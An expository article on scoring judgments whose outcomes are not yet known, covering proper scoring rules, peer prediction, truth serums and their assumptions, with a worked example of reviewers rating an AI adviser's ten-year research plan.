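# Scoring judgments before the outcome is known: peer prediction, truth serums, reciprocal scoring and intermediate questions

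## The problem of scoring a judgment before its outcome is known

Peer prediction, in the broad sense, is a family of methods for rewarding judgments that nobody can yet check against the facts, based on how each person's report compares with other people's. Economists and computer scientists have been designing these methods since the early 2000s, usually under the name "information elicitation without verification". Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 of them in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. Closely related methods include prediction markets that settle on their own closing price, and forecasts of nearer events that bear on a distant one.

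Suppose a company asks an AI adviser how to spend its research budget, and the adviser recommends a ten-year plan. The company will know in ten years whether the plan worked, but it has to decide this month whether to fund it and whether to keep listening to the adviser. It can show the plan to reviewers, human or machine, and ask each how likely it is to succeed. But it can't pay them for being right, because nobody will know who was right until long after the company has spent the money.

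### Proper scoring rules

If the outcome were due next week, the company could use a proper scoring rule: a payment rule under which a forecaster does best on average by stating her true probability. The two standard ones are more than seventy years old. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the Brier score to a 1950 paper by Brier and the logarithmic score at least as far back as Good in 1952. For a yes-or-no event to which the forecaster gives probability p, they work like this:

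- Brier score: a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not.
- Logarithmic score: a score of ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not.

Suppose a reviewer believes that the plan will succeed with probability q, and announces p. Her expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the last term, which depends only on how uncertain she is. She can change (p − q)², which is zero when she announces exactly what she believes. Announcing what she believes is also best under the logarithmic score, because her expected score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is highest at p = q.

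Some intuitive rules fail this test. For instance, the company could pay each reviewer in proportion to the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery show that this "linear" score is not proper. The table compares the three rules for a reviewer who believes the plan has a 0.727 chance of success (a figure derived below).

| Announced probability | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) | Expected linear pay (higher is better) |
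|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.727 (honest) | 0.198 | −0.586 | 0.603 |
| 0.9 | 0.228 | −0.705 | 0.682 |
| 1.0 | 0.273 | minus infinity | 0.727 |

She should claim to be certain under linear pay, but say what she thinks under the other two. In the general definition, which covers forecasts of any kind, S(P, Q) is the score a forecaster expects when she announces P and believes Q. A rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q.

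Public forecasting sites build on these rules. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic one, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). But the features a site adds to a rule can remove the incentive for honesty. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that Good Judgment Open's full scoring system was not proper, and noted that cash prizes for the top few places tempt people to distort their probabilities. Even a plain average of Brier scores can reward forecasters for skipping questions. A forecaster whose average penalty is 0.16 should skip every question with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, including the one about the ten-year plan, even if she knows that probability exactly, because answering would worsen her average. These rules also encourage honesty only if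 the forecaster cares about her expected reward and not about risk.

These are repairable faults, and they arise in the easy case, where the outcome turns up on time.

### Why an outcome can be missing

The obvious reason is that the outcome may be years away. Delay alone doesn't make lying profitable. If the reviewer discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, a payment ten years off is worth about 39 per cent of its face value to her, and multiplying every possible score by 0.39 still leaves the honest report with the best expected score. But delay does weaken her incentives to report honestly and to work. Exaggerating from 0.727 to 0.9 adds 0.030 to her expected Brier penalty if the outcome is immediate, but only about 0.012, after discounting, if it is ten years away. The reward for a week of careful reading shrinks in the same proportion.

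Without a known outcome, the company loses leverage over its reviewers' effort and also can't tell the good reviewers from the bad. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) treats rapid feedback on accuracy as a prerequisite for learning, and people forecasting events in the 2040s don't get it. A verdict that arrives after the decision is also of little use to whoever had to decide. The paper describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because the questions that resolve quickly are often of doubtful importance and the important ones may take decades.

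Some outcomes exist but cost too much to check. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule stays proper even then if there is some chance of a check, since that chance multiplies every expected score by the same constant. A funder who wants honest forecasts of whether ten studies will replicate can pay for one replication, chosen at random, and raise the prize to compensate. So if a check is possible at a tolerable price, a random audit is probably a better tool than peer prediction.

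Forecasts of catastrophes are harder to score because the catastrophe itself can prevent payment. In Lehmann's example, a manager asks a forecaster for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If it does, nobody gets paid, so the forecaster cares only about her score if the firm survives. Her Brier penalty in that case is p², where p is the probability she announces, so she should announce zero whatever she believes. Forecasts of a civilisation-ending pandemic have the same problem. A random audit avoids it by scaling the expected penalty by the same factor whether or not the event happens.

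Counterfactual outcomes are never observed, however long we wait. If the company adopts the plan, it will never learn how the next ten years would have gone without it. Asking two conditional questions and subtracting the answers does not solve the problem. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using mask mandates in the COVID-19 pandemic. Suppose forecasters are asked how many people will die if the government mandates masks, and how many if it does not. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when deaths are high, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may correctly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. The paper proposes asking instead what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately, with everything else held equal, which is the right question but has no outcome to score against.

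A judgment can also affect the outcome used to score it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) mentions an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate and can therefore always make her negative rating match the result. A reviewer who can cancel the ten-year plan is in the same position.

The adviser's recommendation is hard to score for at least two of these reasons. The company won't know for a long time whether the plan succeeds. Even then, whether the advice was good is partly a counterfactual question, because a successful plan may still be worse than the alternative the company turned down. The numbers that follow cover only whether the plan succeeds.

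### The ten-year plan in numbers

The plan will either succeed or fail, and before studying it every reviewer puts the chance of success at 0.5. The reviewers therefore have a common prior, which means that all reporters start from the same probabilities before seeing their signals. A signal is one reporter's private evidence about the question. Here it is the reviewer's impression after reading the plan, which is either favourable or unfavourable. If the plan will succeed, the probability of a favourable impression is 0.8. If it will fail, the probability is 0.3, because some bad plans read well.

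A reviewer can update her belief by Bayes' rule. The probability that a plan is good and gives a favourable signal is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the probability that it is bad and gives one is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A favourable signal therefore has probability 0.55, and the plan's chance of success after one is 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.727. After an unfavourable signal, that chance is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.35) = 0.222.

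A further assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one reporter's signal carries no further information about another's. If a plan will succeed, for example, each reviewer has a 0.8 chance of forming a favourable impression, whatever the other reviewer's impression is. Reviewers who had all read the same glowing summary by a consultant would break this assumption, because their impressions would tend to agree even about a plan that was bound to fail.

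The model has the same structure as the one Miller and colleagues used when they first developed peer prediction, for people rating products or academic papers. It also assumes that reviewers care only about their pay. Lehmann warns that an adviser with a stake in the final decision has another reason to slant her answer, and that such cases need different methods.

### One report as evidence about another

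Reviewers whose signals are conditionally independent can still be used to check each other, because their signals are correlated as long as nobody knows whether the plan will succeed. If the plan will succeed, two reviewers both get favourable signals with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and if it will fail, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The average is 0.365. Two unrelated signals, each favourable with probability 0.55, would both be favourable with probability only 0.3025. The difference comes entirely from the plan, which both reviewers have read.

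So a reviewer's signal changes two of her beliefs:

| Her own signal | Probability of getting it | Her belief that the plan will succeed | Her belief that another reviewer's signal is favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.55 | 0.727 | 0.664 |
| Unfavourable | 0.45 | 0.222 | 0.411 |

The company will have to wait ten years to check the belief in the third column, but it can check the one in the fourth this afternoon by looking at what another reviewer wrote. Every method that scores reports against reports replaces the outcome, in some form, with another report or combination of reports, called the reference report. This is possible because different signals lead to different beliefs about the other person's signal. Miller and colleagues call this property "stochastic relevance" and prove that only a numerical coincidence can destroy it in a model like this one.

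The substitution works only if the other reviewer is honest, because the company sees her report and not her signal. The guarantees therefore describe a truthful equilibrium, in which nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. Miller and colleagues prove that there are payments under which a reviewer who expects her colleague to be honest does strictly worse by lying.

No payment rule based only on reports can make honesty the best policy whatever the other reviewers do. Suppose a reviewer's colleague writes "favourable" on every plan without opening it. The reviewer's pay then varies only with her own report, so whichever report pays more does so after both favourable and unfavourable signals, and in one of those cases it is a lie. Paying the same for both reports avoids this but gives her no reason to be honest. With a real outcome and a proper scoring rule, she could ignore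 her colleague. Without an outcome, a whole panel may settle into an uninformative equilibrium, in which all reviewers give an agreed answer whatever they have seen and nobody gains by departing from it. Reviewers could also agree to swap the labels. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of methods that operate without knowledge of the prior, honesty never pays strictly more than certain agreements of this kind.

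### Simply asking

A cheaper option for the company is to pay each reviewer a flat fee and ask for her opinion. Economists call this introspection, and it is the baseline that every method has to beat.

Miller and colleagues observe that when a reviewer's pay doesn't depend on the report, honest reporting is an equilibrium only in the weak sense, because every other way of reporting is one too. If studying the plan takes any effort, a purely self-interested reviewer won't do it.

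People often report their beliefs honestly without being paid for accuracy. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, reviewed how economists measure beliefs and found that unpaid answers seem to do as well as rather complex paid methods. *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, a study of geopolitical forecasts, found that adding people's stated probabilities to prediction-market prices made forecasts significantly more accurate than the prices alone, so the prices had not captured everything that people would reveal when asked. Peer prediction can even make reports less truthful. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and co-workers, described by Lehmann, participants who played a simple version repeatedly soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while a control group on fixed pay was more truthful.

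Other experiments suggest that payment improves accuracy. Karger and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to different scoring conditions on ten short-run questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. The median standardised error (lower is better) was −0.34 for participants who knew they would not be scored and −0.53 for those competing for a prize under the Brier score.

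Effort probably explains much of the disagreement. Gao's participants only had to report a signal the experimenters gave them, so honesty took no effort. Lehmann contrasts this with an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, in which participants had to guess which of two boxes was the right one. They could draw marbles from the right box as clues, but each draw required a chore. People betting on the true answer did the most chores, people whose bets depended on other participants' answers did fewer, and people on a flat fee did the fewest. Doing the chores led to better guesses.

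Judging a ten-year research plan is much more like the chores than like passing on a ready-made signal, which is a reason to expect payment to help more there than it does in the average experiment. Researchers can't run the comparison on the plan itself, because they would need to know its outcome to tell which reviewers gave better answers, so they have to test their methods on questions that do resolve. In the 2021 study, the answers arrived less than four weeks after the forecasts, and applying the result to a ten-year plan requires a further assumption.

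## How peer prediction rewards honest reports

### Paying people to agree

The simplest way to score one report against another is output agreement, rewarding two reporters when their answers match. Von Ahn and Dabbish's *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* describes an online game that worked this way. The server paired strangers at random, showed both the same image and gave them points when they typed the same word. Nobody told the players to describe the image, but that was the easiest way to match because they couldn't communicate and had only the image in common. In four months of 2003, 13,630 players produced about 1.27 million labels. Fifteen outsiders then looked at six labels for each of twenty images and said that, on average, they would use about five of the six to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it.

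But a player gains nothing by writing a word her partner may not know. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" if she expects her partner to see only a lynx. Von Ahn and Dabbish found that players often agreed first on very general words, such as "man" or "picture", so they banned each agreed word the next time the image came up. The ban produced more varied labels, but players still gained nothing from knowing more than their partners.

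Output agreement has a similar flaw when the answer is yes or no. Suppose the company in the ten-year plan example pays each reviewer a dollar for matching a colleague. With a prior of 0.5 this works, because a reviewer with an unfavourable signal believes there is a 0.589 chance that her colleague has one too. But if the adviser has an excellent record and everyone starts with a prior of 0.9, a reviewer with an unfavourable signal believes there is a 0.66 chance that her colleague has a favourable one. She therefore expects to earn more by writing "favourable", even though her doubts are the most useful information she could give the company.

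Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, showed that these schemes elicit common knowledge, meaning what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on. If both players can tell dogs from other animals but only one can recognise a dachshund, "dog" is common knowledge but "dachshund" isn't. There is always an equilibrium in which both players answer correctly on the basis of common knowledge and either would lose by departing from it.

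Players who try to anticipate each other may do worse than that. In one of Waggoner and Chen's examples, two players must say whether A or B is more likely. Player 1 knows the answer is B, but thinks there is a 0.58 chance that player 2 has only a vague clue pointing to A, so she writes A. Player 2 can work this out and therefore writes A even when she, too, is certain of B.

Waggoner and Chen also proved that no method of scoring reports against reports can guarantee to elicit more than common knowledge without assuming something about how people's information is related. If one expert sits on a panel of people who know nothing, the others' reports don't depend on what she has seen, so scoring her against them can't give her a reason to be honest. Any method that improves on output agreement therefore needs an assumption that rules out such panels.

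### Scoring a prediction instead of a match

Miller and colleagues assume that the company knows how the reviewers' signals are related. Their method has four steps:

1. The company assigns each reviewer a peer, whose report will serve as her reference report.
2. Each reviewer privately reports her signal, "favourable" or "unfavourable".
3. The company uses Bayes' rule to turn her report into a probability that her peer will report "favourable". For the ten-year plan this is the 0.664 or 0.411 worked out earlier.
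4. The company scores that probability against the peer's actual report, using a proper scoring rule.

With the logarithmic rule there are four possible scores:

| Reviewer's report | Probability assigned to a favourable peer report | Score if the peer reports "favourable" | Score if the peer reports "unfavourable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.664 | −0.41 | −1.09 |
| Unfavourable | 0.411 | −0.89 | −0.53 |

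A reviewer with a favourable signal believes that an honest peer will report "favourable" with probability 0.664. If she is honest, her expected score is

0.664 × (−0.41) + 0.336 × (−1.09) = −0.64.

If she lies, it is

0.664 × (−0.89) + 0.336 × (−0.53) = −0.77.

After an unfavourable signal, she expects a score of −0.68 if she reports honestly and −0.81 if she lies. All the scores are negative, but the company can add the same constant to each without changing which report is best.

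The method also works for the plan with the prior of 0.9, where output agreement failed. The company now assigns a probability of 0.78 to a "favourable" report from the colleague if the reviewer reports "favourable", and 0.66 if she reports "unfavourable". A reviewer with an unfavourable signal expects a score of −0.64 if she is honest and −0.68 if she lies. She still thinks that her colleague probably liked the plan, but she no longer has to hide her own view to benefit from that belief, because the company turns her "unfavourable" report into a forecast that her colleague will disagree with her with probability 0.66.

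The general proof uses g(t | s), the probability that a peer has signal t when the reviewer has signal s. If the reviewer reports a, the company scores the forecast g(· | a). If the peer is honest, the reviewer's expected score is the sum over t of g(t | s) × R(t, g(· | a)), where R is the scoring rule. This is the expected score of a forecaster who believes g(· | s) and announces g(· | a). Under a strictly proper rule, it is highest only if the two distributions are the same. Under stochastic relevance, the condition that different signals lead to different beliefs about the peer, they are the same only if a = s. So honesty is strictly best for a reviewer who expects her peer to be honest.

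Miller and colleagues point out that the reviewer doesn't need to do this arithmetic. She reports what she saw and trusts the company to calculate her forecast. They concede that this trust may be hard to win, because an honest reviewer will sometimes score badly by chance and may blame her honesty. They suggest hiring outside auditors. Lehmann is more pessimistic, arguing that incentives don't work on people who can't see how their reports affect their rewards, and that most methods in this family are too complex to explain to them.

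### What it costs to make reviewers read the plan

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer already has a signal. She could instead write "favourable" without opening the plan, for an expected score of −0.716. If she reads the plan and reports honestly, her expected score is −0.656. The difference is only 0.060 because one reviewer's impression is only weakly predictive of another's.

Miller and colleagues solve this by multiplying all the scores by a large enough number, which leaves honesty optimal. If reading the plan takes $300 worth of a reviewer's time, the company has to pay at least $5,000 per point. If it also adds a constant so that nobody loses money, each reviewer earns between $0 and about $3,400, depending on what a single colleague wrote, with an average of about $2,200. The company can reduce the variation by averaging a reviewer's scores against several peers. With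 three or more reviewers, it can also balance its budget by charging each reviewer the amount it owes to another. But then similar reviewers only break even on average, before counting their time, so they have little reason to take part.

### What the theorem assumes

Peer prediction has dishonest equilibria as well as the truthful one, and Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that the dishonest ones often give participants higher payoffs.

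Besides an honest peer, the theorem requires stochastic relevance, which holds for the ten-year plan if the reviewers report at the same time. But Miller and colleagues also allow reviewers to report in turn and see earlier reports. This informs the reviewers but weakens their incentive to report honestly. Suppose ten people have reviewed the plan and eight liked it. The next reviewer is almost sure that it will succeed, whatever she thinks of it. She gives a later reviewer a 0.799 chance of a favourable signal if her own is favourable, and 0.792 if it isn't. Her expected loss from lying falls from about 0.13 to less than 0.001. For a single plan, the company should probably keep the reports secret until they are all in.

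Reviewers must also care only about their expected pay. Miller and colleagues suggest several remedies for reviewers who don't. A company can pay risk-averse reviewers in lottery tickets, so that a higher score means a better chance of winning a fixed prize. It can try to outweigh outside interests by paying more per point. If a reviewer stands to gain $1,000 by writing "favourable", a rate of about $7,500 per point makes an honest report more profitable after an unfavourable signal. This works only if the company knows roughly how large her outside interest is.

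Peer prediction also requires that the reviewer know nothing else that helps her predict her peer. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on an interdisciplinary panel who has some idea of what computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the company asks only for her own opinion, she may shade it towards theirs. Miller and colleagues compare this with Canice Prendergast's economic model, in which employees become "yes men" because they have both an opinion and a hint of what the boss thinks. No scoring rule can extract the employee's own opinion in that model. A partial remedy is to ask separately about each thing on which reviewers may differ, such as the proposal's technical merit and its commercial prospects.

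The example also gives reviewers only two possible impressions, but real impressions come in degrees. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) examines what happens when people with such impressions must choose between two reports, as when a grader calls an essay good if its quality is above 0.7. Methods that reward honesty when there are only two possible impressions generally stop doing so. Two graders whose impressions fall just above and just below the cut-off have almost identical beliefs about their peers but must make different reports, and one of them usually gains by switching. If the graders with the most to gain switch, the cut-off gradually moves.

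Miller and colleagues had already shown how to avoid this problem when there are only two underlying possibilities, such as success and failure. The company sets the cut-off on the reviewer's belief that the plan will succeed. She writes "favourable" if that belief is above 0.5, and the company treats her as having said 0.75. With a quadratic scoring rule, from the same family as the Brier score, she does best by choosing the category that contains her true belief. Miller and colleagues left open whether anything similar is possible in more complicated settings.

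### How a wrong prior makes lying pay

The most demanding assumption is that the reviewers share a prior and the company knows it. Suppose the reviewers' prior is 0.9, because they have heard about the adviser's record, but the company still uses 0.5. It therefore assigns the old probabilities of 0.664 and 0.411. A reviewer with an unfavourable signal believes that her peer will report "favourable" with probability 0.66:

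| Report after an unfavourable signal | Forecast the company enters for her | Her expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable (honest) | 0.411 | −0.77 |
| Favourable (a lie) | 0.664 | −0.64 |

She lies because the lie makes the company enter almost exactly the forecast she believes. The scoring rule still rewards an accurate forecast, but the company has matched that forecast to the wrong report.

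Small errors in the company's prior do no harm in this example. If the company uses a prior of 0.5, honest reporting remains best as long as the reviewers' real prior is between about 0.26 and 0.76. But output agreement, which requires no prior from the company, keeps reviewers honest for any prior between 0.2 and 0.7. Peer prediction has an advantage over output agreement only if the company has a fairly good idea of what the reviewers think before they start reading.

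Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. That is reasonable for restaurants and films, but a company may never have commissioned another ten-year plan like this one. Another option is to choose payments that work for a range of priors. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) takes this approach and treats the choice of payments for two reporters as a linear programming problem. In a simple version for the ten-year plan, the company could pay $4 when two reviewers agree on "favourable" and $6 when they agree on "unfavourable". A reviewer should then write "favourable" only if she thinks her peer will do so with a probability above 0.6. This keeps her honest for any prior between 0.36 and 0.84, so it would suit a company that knows its reviewers are optimistic but not how optimistic.

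### Methods that work without knowing the prior

The company can also ask each reviewer to predict her peer's opinion twice, once before reading the plan and once after, a method that Witkowski and Parkes proposed in 2012. It scores both predictions with a proper scoring rule and infers her signal from whether her prediction rose or fell. The reviewers don't need to have the same prior. A reviewer who goes from 0.55 to 0.664 must have liked the plan. One who started with the more optimistic prior would go from 0.75 to 0.66, and the company would correctly infer an unfavourable signal, although her second prediction is nearly the same as the first reviewer's.

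This only works if the company can reach the reviewers before they have formed an impression. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) states that the method needs a clear separation between the time before the observation and the time after it. That is easy to arrange for a confidential plan but difficult for a restaurant that people have already visited.

Faltings and colleagues designed the Peer Truth Serum so that people report only their signal. A central body publishes the distribution of all reports so far, and later reporters use it as their prior. As in output agreement, a reporter is paid only if her answer matches a peer's, but a match on a rarer answer pays more. The payment for a match on answer x is proportional to 1/R(x), where R(x) is the share of past reports that gave x.

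Suppose that, in the example of the optimistic reviewers, 75 per cent of past reports were favourable. A match on "favourable" then pays 1/0.75 = $1.33 and a match on "unfavourable" pays 1/0.25 = $4. A reviewer with an unfavourable signal expects 0.34 × $4 = $1.36 if she reports honestly and 0.66 × $1.33 = $0.88 if she lies. An honest report is less likely to match her colleague's, but the larger payment for a match more than makes up for this.

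The method works if a reporter's own observation raises the probability of that answer by a larger factor than it raises any other's. Faltings and colleagues call this the self-predicting condition:

P(o | o) / P(o) > P(x | o) / P(x) for every x other than o.

Here P(x) is the probability she gave, before making her own observation, to a peer observing x, and P(x | o) is the probability she gives it after observing o. With two possible answers, the condition requires only that signals be positively correlated. People may differ in how much their observations change their beliefs, and the central body needn't know by how much, whereas the original method requires everyone with the same signal to reach the same belief.

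The method's weakness is that it needs a source for the published distribution. Faltings and colleagues designed it for continuing tasks such as measuring pollution, and their guarantees are weaker early on, when few people have reported. A panel that reviews one plan once has no history. If the company builds one by publishing reports on the plan as they arrive, it faces the problem described earlier. After eight favourable reports out of ten, the threshold for writing "favourable" would have to fall between 0.792 and 0.799, but the published share is 0.8, so even a reviewer who liked the plan would do slightly better to write "unfavourable". Multi-task mechanisms use reports on many similar questions instead of relying on one, but the company has only one ten-year plan.

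### Source, target and expert

Other designs ask one participant to do the forecasting that the company can't do without the prior. Zhang and Chen, in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, introduced a version of this idea, and Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, strengthened it. Three participants take three roles:

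- The target reports her signal.
- The source reports hers.
- The expert predicts the target's report, first without seeing the source's report and then after seeing it.

The expert, the source and the target must share a prior, but the company needn't know it because the expert's predictions already reflect it. The company chooses at random which of the other two is the source and which is the target, after both have reported.

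Suppose the expert has a favourable impression of the ten-year plan. She first predicts that the target will report "favourable" with probability 0.664. She raises this to 0.738 if the source reports "favourable" and lowers it to 0.516 if the source reports "unfavourable". The company pays her the sum of the logarithmic scores of her two predictions, so she should make both honestly.

Schoenebeck and Yu give two ways to pay the others. Write L₁ for the score of the expert's first prediction and L₂ for the score of her second:

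| Version | Expert | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding the source | L₁ + L₂ | L₂ − 3L₁ | 0 |
| Rewarding the target | L₁ + L₂ | −2L₁ | L₂ − L₁ |

In the first version, the source can influence only L₂, so she wants the expert's second prediction to be as good as possible and does best by telling the expert the truth. A source with a favourable signal expects L₂ to be −0.61 if she is honest and −0.71 if she lies, averaged over what the expert and the target might have seen.

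The second version is less intuitive, because the target earns money when her answer turns out to be more probable than the expert first thought. If the expert and the source both liked the plan, a target who reports "favourable" earns ln(0.738 / 0.664) = 0.11, and one who reports "unfavourable" loses 0.25. The target doesn't know what the other two have seen, but her own signal is evidence about it. If her signal is favourable, she expects to gain 0.016 by reporting it honestly and to lose 0.075 by lying.

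The proof relies on a symmetry of the logarithmic scoring rule. The source's report changes the probability of the target's answer by the same ratio as the target's answer changes the probability of the source's report. Paying the target for the first change is therefore the same as scoring her on how well her answer predicts the source's report, and because the rule is proper, she does best by answering honestly. Other scoring rules lack this symmetry. Schoenebeck and Yu constructed a case in which a target scored with the Brier rule expects 0.088 if she is honest and 0.099 if she misreports one of her signals. The first version of their mechanism, however, keeps its truthful equilibrium with any strictly proper rule.

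Both versions need a slightly stronger form of stochastic relevance, in which the source's signal must still be informative to an expert who has a signal of her own. With this assumption, Schoenebeck and Yu prove more than Miller and colleagues did. They show that the three participants together earn strictly more by being honest than in any other equilibrium, except those in which they only relabel the answers. This is because the three payments in both versions add up to 2(L₂ − L₁), twice the improvement in the expert's prediction, and distorting or discarding a signal can't make it more informative about another.

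The company has to obtain the first prediction before the expert learns what the source wrote. Schoenebeck and Yu also give a single-round version, in which the company tells the expert either nothing or a made-up source report. If she gets a made-up report, she makes her one prediction as if it were real, and the company pays for that prediction only if the real report matches.

An expert who has read the plan can also account for things that statistics on past reports would miss. Schoenebeck and Yu mention a referee who likes a paper but knows its topic is unpopular. A formula fitted to papers on all topics would mispredict her colleagues' ratings, but a human expert can adjust for the topic. The expert could also be a machine-learning model, and researchers have since tried language models in this role.

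## The Bayesian truth serum and the experiments on it

In Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism, one participant predicts and the other two report what they saw. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in *Science* in 2004, every participant does both. The company still doesn't need to know the reviewers' prior.

### Two questions and two scores

Each reviewer of the ten-year plan answers two questions:

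1. Is your impression of the plan favourable or unfavourable?
2. What share of the reviewers will give each answer?

The company pays for both. The answer to the first question earns an information score:

information score of answer k = ln(x_k / y_k).

Here x_k is the share of reviewers who gave answer k, and y_k is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. The score is positive if the answer is more common than the panel predicted, or "surprisingly common". The second question earns a prediction score:

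prediction score = α × the sum over all answers k of x_k ln(p_k / x_k).

Here p_k is the share that this reviewer predicted for answer k, and α is a positive number that sets how much predictions count. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. It is a form of the logarithmic scoring rule, so a reviewer does best by predicting honestly. If α is 1, the reviewers' total scores add up to zero across the panel.

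In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) explain why a surprisingly common answer should be an honest one. Their example is a survey that asks people whether they have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have done so tend to think the practice is more common than others do. An exaggerator therefore expects the group's average prediction, which includes the guesses of scrupulous taxpayers, to be too low. This means she expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. A scrupulous taxpayer expects the same of "no", and neither has to believe that she is in the majority.

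Psychologists had documented this pattern before 2004. In a 1977 experiment by Ross, Greene and House, students willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign gave higher estimates of how many others would do it than students who refused. The researchers called this a false consensus effect. Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be rational, because a person's own opinion is a sample of one from the population.

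In the ten-year plan, a reviewer who liked the plan predicts that 66.4 per cent of the panel will report "favourable", and one who disliked it predicts 41.1 per cent. In a very large panel of honest reviewers, the scores are:

| | If the plan will succeed | If the plan will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Share reporting "favourable" | 80% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of the predictions for "favourable" | 60.3% | 47.5% |
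| Information score for "favourable" | +0.28 | −0.46 |
| Share reporting "unfavourable" | 20% | 70% |
| Geometric mean of the predictions for "unfavourable" | 37.6% | 49.8% |
| Information score for "unfavourable" | −0.63 | +0.34 |

A reviewer with a favourable signal believes that the plan will succeed with probability 0.727. If she is honest, her expected information score is

0.727 × 0.28 + 0.273 × (−0.46) = +0.08.

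If she lies, it is

0.727 × (−0.63) + 0.273 × 0.34 = −0.37.

A reviewer with an unfavourable signal expects a score of +0.12 if she is honest and −0.29 if she lies. With α set to 1, her honest prediction of 41.1 per cent receives a prediction score of −0.03 if the plan will fail and −0.32 if it will succeed.

The serum also works on the optimistic panel, with a prior of 0.9, where output agreement failed. A reviewer on that panel with an unfavourable signal expects an information score of +0.11 for reporting "unfavourable" and −0.19 for reporting "favourable". If she is honest, she will probably lose a little, but she will gain a lot if many others share her doubts. The company does not need to know that the panel is optimistic to get this result.

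The proof shows that the serum does more than reward a good guess about other people's opinions. Write ω for the plan's true outcome, k for the reviewer's answer and t for the signal of some other reviewer. In a very large honest panel, the share of reviewers who give answer k is P(k | ω), and a reviewer with signal t predicts that this share will be P(k | t). The information score for k is therefore the average, over the other reviewers, of

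ln [P(k | ω) / P(k | t)].

By Bayes' rule and conditional independence, this equals

ln [P(ω | k, t) / P(ω | t)].

The denominator is the probability that the other reviewer gives to the true outcome, and the numerator is the probability she would give it if she also knew k. For example, if the plan will succeed, a colleague who liked it would raise her probability of success from 0.727 to 0.877 on learning that another reviewer liked it too. The information score measures how much an answer would improve a typical colleague's forecast of the plan's success. Because the logarithmic rule is proper, a reviewer maximises the expected improvement by reporting what she saw.

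### What the theorem assumes

Prelec's theorem requires a very large panel with a common prior, in which everyone with the same signal reaches the same belief about everyone else. The answers must come from a fixed list, so a reviewer can say "favourable" but not "73 per cent". As with the methods in the previous section, honesty is only one of several equilibria, and a panel can agree on another.

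The panel has to be large because a reviewer's own answer counts towards that answer's frequency. In a panel of three, her answer makes up a third of the total, which raises her score most if the answer would otherwise be rare. If the other two reviewers are honest, a reviewer who liked the ten-year plan expects an information score of 0.20 for saying so and 0.28 for lying. In a panel of ten, honesty has the higher expected score in this example. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, regard the assumption of an infinite group as the serum's biggest limitation.

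Several researchers have designed versions for small groups. Witkowski and Parkes found one that works with three or more people on yes-or-no questions. For each reviewer, the company picks two colleagues, a reference reviewer and a peer:

1. It takes the reference reviewer's prediction of the share who will report "favourable", say 0.664.
2. It moves that number up if the reviewer being scored reports "favourable", and down by the same amount if she reports "unfavourable". The shift is as large as it can be without taking either number outside the range from 0 to 1. Here it is 0.336, which gives 1.0 or 0.328.
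3. It scores the new number as a forecast of the peer's report, using a quadratic rule such as the Brier score.

A quadratic rule gives the higher expected score to whichever of two forecasts is closer to the true probability. If a reviewer and the reference reviewer both liked the plan, the peer's chance of a favourable signal is 0.738, which is closer to the forecast of 1.0 than to the forecast of 0.328. If she disliked it but the reference reviewer liked it, the chance is 0.516, which is closer to 0.328. Honesty gives her the higher expected score in both cases, and the company doesn't need to know the prior. The company pays her separately for her own prediction.

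Lehmann lists later versions of the Bayesian truth serum that allow more than two answers, need only two participants, or replace the common prior with weaker assumptions. Most are more complicated than the original. Kong and Schoenebeck write that the small-group versions they reviewed generally lacked an analysis of dishonest equilibria.

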